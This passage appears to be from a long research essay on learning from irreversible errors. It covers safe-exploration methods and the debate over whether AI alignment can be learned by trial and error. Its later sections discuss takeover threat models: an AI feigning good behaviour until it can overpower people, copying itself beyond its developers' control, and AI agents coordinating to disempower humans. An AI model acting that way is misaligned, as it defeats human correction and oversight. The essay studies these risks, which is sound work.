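Waymo has since come close to 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, carrying passengers on public roads. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. It also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its cars were still involved in roughly 185 crashes that hurt someone, whoever was at fault.

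That looks like a good bargain, and Kalra (2017) described roughly the same one to the US Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*. She compared driverless cars to teenagers, who need experience to become good drivers but put themselves and others at risk while they get it. She suggested allowing a small number of cars at first and raising the limit once they had proved safe in use.

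A fatal crash can't be undone for the person who dies in it, but the company, its engineers and the other cars survive and can learn from what went wrong. Driverless cars therefore belong to the middle case, in which failures are severe but some learner survives them. Premise 5 can hold in this case if the benefits are large enough and the people at risk accept that risk. Starting with a few cars helps because it limits how much harm one undiscovered fault can do.

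Starting small doesn't protect anyone if a single failure can destroy everything. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster each time somebody uses it for a certain task. The developers don't know this and test it. About 3,000 trials would give them a 95% chance of discovering the problem, but only by causing the disaster.

If all 3,000 trials went well, the testers could report with 95% confidence that the risk of failure was no more than 1 in 1,000. Even that figure would apply only if later uses resembled the tests and the system stayed the same. An agent that kept learning would gradually become different from the one they had tested. An agent like the survivalist might also have recognised the trials as tests and behaved well only until they ended.

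## Learning to avoid fatal errors without committing them

Most people who avoid poisonous mushrooms have never eaten one. They learned which ones were deadly from someone else, who probably hadn't eaten one either. An agent can borrow knowledge in the same way. It can ask a mentor to show it a safe action, work under a supervisor who stops it before it makes a fatal error, or practise in a simulation, where such an error doesn't actually kill it. But the knowledge always comes from outside the agent, so the agent can still die if the source is wrong or incomplete.

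### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues analyze an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and gets no resets. At every step it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the gap between its total reward and the mentor's when both start from the same state. In Heaven or Hell, where the two buttons are unlabelled, the agent asks once and copies the answer.

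If the agent asked for help at every step, the mentor would be doing the whole job. To ask less often, the agent has to apply what the mentor showed it in one state to similar states, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. They assume that copying the mentor's action from another state lowers the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the mentor's own choice in the current state, by at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two states. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so a lesson about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the measure of distance placed the two spots far apart.

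In the lake, whether the assumption holds depends on how much fish the mentor leaves. A mentor that always leaves 50 tons takes 10 from a stock of 60. If the agent copies that catch when the stock is 59, it leaves 49 tons, which is harmless. A mentor that always leaves 5 tons, the least the lake can survive on, also keeps its own lake alive, but it takes 55 tons from a stock of 60. An agent that copies this catch when the stock is 59 leaves 4 tons and kills the lake.

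The proof starts from an easy problem and adds one difficulty at a time. Each step is a "reduction", meaning it solves a harder problem using a solution to an easier one.

In the easy problem, the agent guesses what the mentor would do, and the mentor then reveals the right answer. Wrong guesses do no lasting harm. Suppose there are two possible actions and 1,000 policies that the mentor might be following. The agent can guess the action that most of the policies consistent with the answers so far would choose. Each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining policies, so the agent makes at most nine mistakes, however long it runs.

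In the first reduction, the agent asks for answers only on a random fraction of steps, say 1%, and learns only from those. It makes at most nine mistakes on those steps. Because they are a random sample of all steps, it should expect no more than about 900 mistakes in total.

The second reduction makes mistakes dangerous. Before acting, the agent now searches its memory for a state within a distance ε of the present one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor does. It may still make 900 mistakes, but each will be an action that the mentor chose somewhere close by. Compared with the mentor,

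extra risk of catastrophe ≤ L × ε × number of mistakes

If ε is small enough that each mistake adds at most a one-in-a-million risk, 900 mistakes add less than 0.1% over the agent's whole life.

The third reduction uses the bound on the agent's extra risk to limit how much reward it loses relative to the mentor. This needs a proof because an agent could avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. The agent never observes how dangerous anything is, so it behaves the same way whatever the dangers are, and the bound on extra risk has to hold for every pattern of danger that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose a pattern in which the "catastrophe" is reaching states that the mentor would have been less likely to reach. The bound applies to this pattern too, which keeps the agent close to the mentor's path and so to the mentor's reward. They show that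 its regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on its extra risk.

As far as they know, this is the first guarantee of its kind for an environment with irreversible errors and infinitely many states.

### How often the agent has to ask

The guarantee is that both regret and the number of questions are "sublinear", meaning they grow more slowly than time. Suppose the number of questions in a run of T steps is T^0.75. A run of 10,000 steps then needs 1,000 questions, and a run of 100 million steps needs a million, so the share of steps on which the agent asks falls from 10% to 1%. The average regret per step also falls as runs get longer.

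How quickly these averages fall depends on n, the number of dimensions of the state space, or roughly how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. In the bounds that Plaut and colleagues prove, regret and questions both grow approximately as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For the lake, n could be 1, since only the stock matters. The table shows how long a run must be before the bound on the share of steps with a question falls to 10% or 1%, ignoring constant factors.

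| Dimensions | Questions grow as | Steps for 10% | Steps for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | T^0.83 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 5 | T^0.92 | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | T^0.95 | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, an agent that took a thousand steps a second would need more than twenty times the age of the universe to bring the bound down to 10%. A robot with a camera deals with far more than ten dimensions.

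The agent needs an answer from every neighbourhood of the state space it might visit. Halving ε doubles the number of neighbourhoods in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier work on environments where every error is recoverable arrived at the same exponent, so danger doesn't seem to be the cause of this growth. These are worst-case figures. An agent that stayed in a small part of the state space would ask less, and one that started with recorded examples might not need to ask about the whole space.

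Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One part of it takes a lot of computation, and the agent must measure the distance between states perfectly. In practice, the agent must recognise every unfamiliar situation as unfamiliar, because it won't ask for help if it mistakes a new danger for something familiar. How to do this is a major open problem in machine learning.

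The mentor's policy also has to be simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. And since the agent is compared only with its mentor, it inherits the gaps in the mentor's knowledge. If the mentor doesn't know that lakes can collapse, an agent that imitates it perfectly will empty the lake just as the mentor would.

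### Mentors who are safe but not very good

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, lets the agent do better than its mentor, because it can observe rewards as well as the mentor's choices. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking a best action. An earlier form of the method needed a mentor whose most likely choice was the best one, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. Under these weaker conditions, an old fisher who chose its catch on a whim would qualify, provided it never left fewer than 20 tons and sometimes left 50.

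The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. At regular intervals it picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If so, the agent treats the action as safe, because the mentor never does anything fatal. If not, it lets the mentor decide and watches what the mentor does.

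The agent needs little help. If its planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its requests for help grows only about tenfold, and the bound on its average regret falls to about a tenth. That is a much better rate than in the table above, but Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent can eventually ask about every state if there are finitely many, whereas in the real world it never sees exactly the same state twice.

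The method can also fail if the mentor makes even rare fatal errors. If the old fisher might empty the lake once in a hundred years, the agent could learn that the mentor sometimes does this and conclude that it is safe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that certain kinds of exploration are eventually fatal, then propose an agent called Mentee, which works in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Like AIXI, Mentee weighs hypotheses about its environment, but it also weighs hypotheses about its mentor's policy. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. When it doesn't defer, it does whatever it believes will earn the most reward.

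Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. If it kept deferring at a steady rate because there was more to learn, it would eventually gain infinite information, which is impossible. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own policy consistently earned less and would change it. Its expected reward therefore approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

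This comparison is lenient too, though, because it starts from Mentee's current state, even if that is a trap. Under Plaut and colleagues' definition, Mentee's regret would grow with every step it spent there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't guaranteed Mentee's overall safety. Mentee leaves exploration to the mentor, but it could still destroy itself by doing what it wrongly believes is best.

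In one experiment, an approximate version of Mentee navigated a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, where an agent that fell in lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and than each of three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. This result is encouraging because people, like this mentor, often know what would be fatal without knowing what would be best. However, the mentor had a complete map of the traps.

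Cohen and colleagues chose a mentor that acts itself over one that only vetoes the agent's choices. A person may never carry out some complicated and deadly sequence of actions because it wouldn't occur to them, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it. But if the supervisor can reliably spot risky actions, Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

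### A supervisor with a veto

Saunders and colleagues tried the veto in 2017 with agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then permanently replaced the person, and the game returned to full speed. Unlike the list in ShieldPPO, the Blocker could stop a mistake that no agent had made before.

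The researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | One per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

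In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder, partly because dying could raise the agent's score. The player runs from a coyote and scores by eating birdseed. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat part of Level 1, where it scored more than it could on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented most deaths for a long time. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, so the Blocker probably failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

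The agent tried things partly at random and kept whatever scored well, so in practice it searched for the Blocker's mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. Some of those mistakes came from the human labels. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

They also estimated how much more human time harder cases would take. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed about 120 catastrophic examples. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already learned elsewhere to avoid the forbidden zone, and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms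 and ledges to fall from, an agent might take 100 million frames to reach all the ledges, so a person would have to watch for at least a year.

A safer agent makes the supervisor's job longer, because the near-disasters to learn from come less often. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with agents that seek out catastrophes while the supervisor is there to block them, and calling the supervisor back only when the agent gets near a dangerous or unfamiliar region. Knowing when to call the supervisor back requires a warning system that never misses a new danger, the same requirement that makes Plaut and colleagues' method impractical.

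The agent could also avoid every catastrophe in these games at the last moment. In many real disasters, the decisive error comes much earlier, and the supervisor would have to understand the task well enough to recognize it.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, reduced how much a person has to watch the agent in a different way, by having the agent call for help after it gets stuck. Their system, PAINT, handles cases such as a robot arm that pushes an object off the table and can't pick it up again. It trains a classifier to recognise states from which the agent can't recover by itself. When the estimated chance of recovery falls below 50%, the agent asks a person for a reset. The person also labels some of the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible, and the agent learns to avoid the irreversible ones.

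A person can label a whole recording with few checks. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so they only have to find where the change happened. They can check the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A recording of 100,000 steps takes about 17 checks. In a simulated maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states.

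PAINT needed 80 resets in a simulated robot-arm task with a mug and 124 in one with a peg, or roughly one per 25,000 steps, and the resets became less frequent as training went on. It needed about 750 in a task with a running robot that could flip onto its back. If irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as reversible, and the agent can then stay stuck for a long time before requesting a reset.

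PAINT's agent still makes the errors it is learning to avoid, and it relies on a person to put the mug back on the table. The method makes deaths rarer and less damaging where a reset is possible, but it cannot help a fisher whose lake has collapsed for good.

### Dying only in a model

An agent can make its fatal errors in a simulation, where they do no harm. Saunders and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation is accurate and the agent can apply what it learns to the real world. They consider it infeasible for many tasks that involve people, where safety matters most, because nobody can simulate how people would change their strategies in response to the AI. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations that its laboratory training didn't include.

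Recent methods therefore start with a simulation and then learn cautiously in the real world. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SOOPER. It begins with a policy that is safe but not very good, which may come from a simulator or old recordings. It also learns a model of its surroundings and estimates how wrong that model might be. Every action can cause harm, such as the damage a robot does by hitting things, and a designer sets a limit on the total.

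Before each real action, the agent adds up

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy

If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. The agent can therefore try something new as long as it expects that it could still retreat if its model were wrong in the worst way the agent considers plausible.

The agent runs its bold experiments inside the learned model. An imagined run ends whenever the cautious policy would have had to step in, and the agent is then credited only with a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. The agent can learn from these endings much of what it would learn from deaths in ordinary training. It learns to avoid them if it can earn more by staying within the limit, and it can go through any number of them without causing real damage.

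Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. In their experiments, SOOPER was safer and achieved higher rewards than competing methods on standard simulated tasks. They also ran it on real hardware.

The proof assumes that the true world is among those the agent considers possible at the start, and that the cautious policy is safe in all of them. It also assumes that the agent starts afresh after each episode, and that small changes in the situation or the action have only small effects, with a known limit on their size. The lake breaks this last assumption, so a model based on it could miss the lake's collapse point.

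Imperfect models cause failures in experiments as well as in theory. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) deals with robots whose movements don't always go as planned. Its method drastically reduced safety violations and reached the goal more often than a standard method, but some violations remained, mainly because of poor settings in the model that predicts danger. Making the standard method more cautious made it safer but worse at the task. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated walking robots with a recovery policy that takes over when they get into difficulty, and it ranks methods by how many times a robot falls before it first succeeds. That measure is sensible for a robot that can get up again, but its use suggests that researchers still expect falls during training.

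Language-model agents have a similar problem when they use computers, since they can't always take back a payment or restore a deleted file. *R-WoM* (2025) cites such irreversible actions as a reason simple trial and error is infeasible for these agents, and has a model predict the results of several possible actions before the agent chooses one. In *From Word to World* (2025), a language model that had learned to predict the environment checked irreversible actions before the agent took them. In a simulated online shop, this raised the success rate of every agent tested, especially for medium-sized models. Between two and ten checks worked best.

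An agent that has a world model may still use it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents the option of simulating an action before taking it, but the agents it tested failed to use this tool for foresight. In one of its illustrations, an agent trapped in a room can try to break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. A simulation would show that the door won't give way and that the vent leads out.

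By November 2026, the results had improved but were still not good enough for situations where errors are irreversible. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that checking actions before carrying them out reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them, and warns that agents with access to real accounts need further safeguards. The experiments all used simulated environments with fictitious users.

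### Learning in stages

A beginner can also start where mistakes are small. Cohen and colleagues compare this to bringing up a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she can recover from nearly every mistake. She may break an arm but not her neck, and she can learn from the broken arm because she survives it. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Plaut and colleagues would like to add such experiences to their theory, in which an agent has no equivalent of the food poisoning that makes a person more careful about what they eat.

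Kosoy has suggested a condition under which learning in stages could work even where some errors are fatal. It involves a series of learners, each more powerful than the one before. The weakest has a small chance ε₀ of falling into a trap at each step, and it runs for T₀ steps, few enough that ε₀ × T₀ is far below 1. For example, a risk of one in 10,000 per step gives a total risk of about 1% over 100 steps. The next learner starts with everything the weakest one observed, and that knowledge must keep its own risk small too, although it can do far more damage. The same must hold at every later stage.

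Risk accumulates across stages. If each stage carries a 1% risk of falling into a trap, the chance of avoiding every trap over 50 stages is only about 60%. The agent therefore has to learn enough at each stage to make the next one safer, or the series has to be short.

History offers some evidence that people can learn about a potentially fatal danger before they risk it. The first people to experiment with electricity arguably knew too little physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world. Before the Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb, physicists had learned enough from earlier, weaker experiments to worry about the specific danger that it might ignite the atmosphere.

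A researcher who discussed the idea with Kosoy doubted that our world satisfies the condition. The researcher argued that people can't learn to prevent nuclear war by going through several, and that an algorithm that is safe only in worlds satisfying the condition may not be safe in ours. Kosoy replied that the condition doesn't require any nuclear wars, because people already know from earlier stages that they would be disastrous. It remains unclear which kinds of world reliably provide such knowledge in time. They also disagreed about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The researcher saw them as a problem that people solved with science and policy, not by trial and error. Kosoy pointed out that, as far as anyone in the discussion knew, governments acted only after some damage was apparent.

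Several features of the world make it easier to learn in stages. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, most damage stays local and fades, and small things often behave like large ones. A fisher can learn about collapse by ruining a pond, provided that it has other ponds, and then fish a lake more carefully. But it can't learn everything about the sea from ponds. If boats from another coast are already taking half the sea's catch, a fisher that has never shared its water may empty the sea even if it fishes as carefully as it learned to in ponds.

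## Whether alignment can be found by trial and error

AI developers are in a position similar to that fisher's. In this version of the argument from repeated death, they are the learners. They train a system, see what goes wrong, fix what they can, and move on to a more powerful one, changing their methods until the failures stop. Premise 1 holds as long as somebody survives each failure and can apply its lesson, so the fatal error would be one that nobody survives.

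In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that people can't handle existential risks by trial and error. He defines these as risks that threaten to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to limit its potential drastically and permanently. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine whose makers give it the wrong goal by mistake. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. People have learned something about coping with epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods by going through many of them. Nobody can learn about extinction in this way, so Bostrom concludes that people have to foresee existential risks and pay to prevent them. He also warns that institutions shaped by survivable disasters may not be suited to managing existential risks.

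The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky came close to the opposite conclusion in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He compared anticipation, which tries to prevent harm before it happens, with resilience, which relies on recovering from harm and learning from it. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that anticipation works only if people know what the harm would be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse, and it calls these demands "often impossibly" large. Forbidding every trial that might go wrong also keeps people from learning what those trials would have taught them, including how to be safer. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes Wildavsky's remark that without new errors "there is also less new learning". In a 1979 letter to *American Scientist*, he denied that the breakdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor had refuted his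 view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

His case depends on what he called the rule of sacrifice. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) explains that, under this rule, a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, if one fishing town ruins its lake, the other towns along the coast learn to take fewer fish. Short points out that this works only if the parts fail separately, and that a failure in a large and tightly connected system can spread.

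Bostrom and Wildavsky therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Wildavsky wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses", which excludes trials that could cause extinction. But they still conflict over dangers that people understand badly. Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. Advanced AI doesn't meet either condition very well, so under his rule people should learn from errors, while Bostrom thinks there may be nobody left to learn. Which of them is right about AI depends on whether one failure could destroy humanity.

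### The one-shot argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks it could. He made the argument in 2022, and Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates it at length, mainly to correct what he regards as misreadings. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

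- At some point, people will build AI that is able to stop them from correcting it, for instance by killing them all.
- Any AI that they can safely experiment on before then will differ from it in ways that matter.
- What they learn from the earlier AI may therefore not be enough, and if it isn't, they won't get another try.

In 2022, Yudkowsky imagined time going back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which of their ideas worked. So he accepts something very like the argument from repeated death if there is a reset, but he doesn't believe there will be one.

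The argument holds even if some mistakes aren't fatal. Yudkowsky's example is a company that makes athletic shoes. It can redesign a shoe as often as it likes, but if the business fails, the founders usually can't start it again, because the investors have run out of money or the staff have lost hope. In the same way, developers may correct thousands of faults in their AI systems and still have only one try at the project as a whole.

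The failure doesn't have to be sudden, either. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts along much of its border. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invader to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the German army came through faster than they had planned for, and France fell. The French could watch the invasion happen as one battalion after another crossed the border, but they couldn't use what they saw to rebuild the forts in time.

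This example is less one-sided than Yudkowsky makes it, since Germany also had only one try at its invasion and succeeded. Having only one try makes a project harder, but we can't tell from that alone how likely the project is to fail.

### A repair that prevented all further repairs

Developers might reply that they will keep the ability to correct their systems. Yudkowsky's best example is an engineering team that kept this ability.

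NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in 1976. No technician could visit it, so the engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. By November 1982, its battery was deteriorating, and the engineers sent an update meant to keep it from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna turned away, and the lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a correction to the update. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing so they could reach the lander, but they never regained contact.

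Without the radio link, any serious software fault would have been permanent and could have ended the mission. The link let the engineers repair every software fault except one that broke the link itself. But a repair could cause that fault, because each one replaced some of the lander's software and might replace the wrong part.

The link doesn't seem to have been a bad idea, since the lander lasted more than six years and NASA had planned for only 90 days. Yudkowsky compares such a safeguard to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't make it weightless, so it falls if they stop working. Similarly, the lander was still out of reach on Mars when its antenna moved and the link failed.

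Developers correct an AI system by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off. Most faults don't interfere with these methods. For example, a model that gets historical facts wrong can still be retrained. But a model that hides its mistakes from the people who train it, or copies itself to a computer they don't control, has a fault that interferes with correction. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it. Losing corrigibility is worse than most other faults because it stops people from fixing both that fault and any others.

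An AI system differs from the lander in two ways, one of which could make it harder to correct and the other easier. The lander had no aims, so it was only bad luck that the error affected its antenna. An AI that wanted to keep its aims would have a reason to disable the means of correcting it, just as the survivalist fisher has a reason to resist being switched off. But people can physically reach the computers that run an AI, at least at first, whereas Viking 1 was out of reach from launch.

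NASA's engineers also survived their mistake and could build other spacecraft. Yudkowsky says the same of the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993. The mission was a single try for a scientist who had staked a career on it, but not for humanity. Losing an AI system's "antenna" would be final only if the system could then do so much harm that nobody was left who could build another.

### Whether any AI will be able to prevent correction

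Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines this premise most closely in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He first argues that a potentially fatal error is a reason for alarm only if the error is reasonably likely. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water, for example, is making a "critical try", because if the water contains a deadly poison, they won't learn from the mistake. They drink anyway because poison is very unlikely.

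Carlsmith then asks what conditions would put AI in a position to make a fatal error possible. He answers using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which AI has when it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four ways AI could gain this advantage.

| Type of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view on avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | Possible if the rest of the world stays powerful enough, and worth working towards |
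| Coordination | A group of AI agents that are able to act together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | A group of AI agents that all seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | A group of AI agents that seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term version, because people have time to deal with each attempt |

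Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever getting a unilateral advantage. They could spread power widely and keep improving their defences, although this would be difficult if one AI very quickly became much more capable than the rest. But the defences may themselves be AI. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. If all these systems joined forces, people might have nothing left to oppose them with. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that aren't agents and on technology that people can check, and keeping AI agents from communicating in ways that nobody can monitor. He still expects some group of AI agents to get a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

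Agents might also act at the same time without planning to. A war could make it easier for all of them to seize power, or one agent's attempt could prompt the others to join in for a share of the gains.

Yudkowsky argues that a plan in which AI systems restrain each other is a way to survive a one-shot problem, but the problem is still one-shot, because if the plan fails, everyone is dead and nobody can try another. He also expects superintelligent systems to negotiate a deal among themselves that leaves humans out. This is almost exactly Carlsmith's coordination case, which Carlsmith agrees is hard to avoid. They seem to differ mainly on how likely AI agents are to take such an opportunity once they have it, a question Carlsmith deliberately leaves open.

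Still, the distinction between the four types matters for trial and error. If an AI agent tries to take over and fails because the rest of the world is too strong for it, people survive to study the kind of failure they were worried about. Carlsmith mentions catching AI in an attempted takeover as one way of learning from a failure that isn't existential. If the same agent had been strong enough to succeed alone, nobody could have learned from the flaw. Keeping power spread out therefore lets people learn from more of their errors, even if it can't protect them from every one.

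Getting through the first critical try may not be enough. Carlsmith notes that developers might next build something more powerful. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that most of the increase in AI's abilities will happen after people have stopped contributing much to it. Building one AI that cares about people would then be much easier than ensuring that it and its successors keep building AIs that also care about people, with nobody to correct a mistake.

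### How much carries over from weaker systems

In 2026, people argued mostly about the other premise, that the AI they can safely experiment on will differ in important ways from the AI that could kill them.

Yudkowsky believes this partly because the experiments have to be safe. Lending someone ten dollars and getting it back doesn't show that they can be trusted with a billion, because someone who would steal the billion has no reason to steal the ten. A weak AI that reasons correctly will realise that it can't overpower anyone, so we would expect it to behave well whether it wishes people well or would turn on them if it had the chance.

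The other part of his reason is that new conditions cause new failures even when nobody is hiding anything. When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had long experience with space probes and knew all the relevant physics. It lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could have put the probe in a vacuum chamber and spun it in a centrifuge, but no test on Earth would have reproduced those eleven months. Developers understand the inside of an AI system far less than NASA understood valves, and the step from a weak AI to a superintelligent one is surely bigger than the step from a test chamber to space.

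*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Paul Christiano, 2022) replies to the 2022 version of the argument. Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. He accused Yudkowsky of sliding from the first claim to the second. Carlsmith makes a similar point with the moon landing, a complicated project that succeeded the first time because the people behind it had learned enough from similar but less dangerous cases.

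Yudkowsky answered in 2026 that he had never said people should learn nothing from earlier systems. He says that NASA would have failed sooner without its earlier probes, but that the lessons weren't enough.

If that is his claim, he and his critics disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Several commenters on the 2026 essay said so, and one added that the essay does nothing to settle the question. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the amount matters. Suppose a powerful AI could have 20 separate flaws, each with an even chance of proving fatal, and that work on weaker systems removes some of them in advance. If it removes ten, the chance that none of the others is fatal is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it removes 18, the chance is 25%, so people could have learned nine-tenths of what they needed to know and still probably die.

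The result depends just as much on how deadly each flaw is. If each flaw has a 5% chance of being fatal instead of 50%, removing ten flaws gives people a 60% chance of survival, and removing 18 gives them 90%. One commenter describes the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on controlling AI that may not be trustworthy, in nearly these terms. By this account, Yudkowsky thinks a single important difference between the weaker and the stronger AI is probably enough to be fatal. Shlegeris must think either that it takes many more differences or that each is much less likely to exist.

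Nobody knows the real numbers, but Yudkowsky made a rough guess about one of them in 2022. A clever enough AI may deliberately behave well to deceive its developers. He guessed that this problem is typical in how early it appears, in which case about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after it. Developers could try to bring the later problems on early, in a laboratory, but he doubted that they would foresee all of the dangerous ones, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that kept working in a much more capable system.

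Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who had criticised Yudkowsky's framing in 2022, gave a more hopeful account in the 2026 discussion. He accepts that there will be critical tries. He says that AI at each level of ability has some probability of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that what people do beforehand with weaker AI can change that probability substantially. They can study how weaker systems go wrong, strengthen the world's defences, and use those systems for work such as alignment research. How much this helps depends on how long people have at each stage, how well they use the time, and how similar each generation of AI is to the next. Marks's account is close to Kosoy's idea of learning in stages, except that Marks also expects the weaker AI to do some of the work.

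That makes it harder to say which try is the critical one. Another commenter thinks most of the problem lies in handing AI safety over to AI systems that will do it well. The critical try could then be the handover, the first time the AI systems could take control if they all conspired, or the point when they eventually build a superintelligence.

Drawing on the study of forecasting, one commenter argues that nothing is completely unique and that people can usually learn something from similar cases. The commenter wants an argument from anyone who claims that one future step will differ in kind from every earlier one, because experience with forecasts gives us reason to doubt such claims. This seems fair, but Yudkowsky does have an argument for one such difference. He argues that the first AI that could get away with a takeover will be the first for which good behaviour isn't simply the sensible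 strategy.

His historical examples are good evidence that experience can fall short even when serious people have a great deal of it. They can't show that it will fall short here, because he chose them from failures, as Carlsmith chose the moon landing from successes. Given the one-shot argument, developers aren't justified in assuming that trial and error will work, but the argument doesn't prove that it will fail.

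### Problems that nobody notices

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that developers can at least learn from the failures they survive. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, doubts this. Iterative design means trying something, seeing what goes wrong, and trying again. Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI, people will probably survive, so he looks at how it could fail. A sudden jump in ability or a deliberately deceptive AI would make it fail, but he concentrates on cases where people don't see what went wrong, which don't require a very capable AI.

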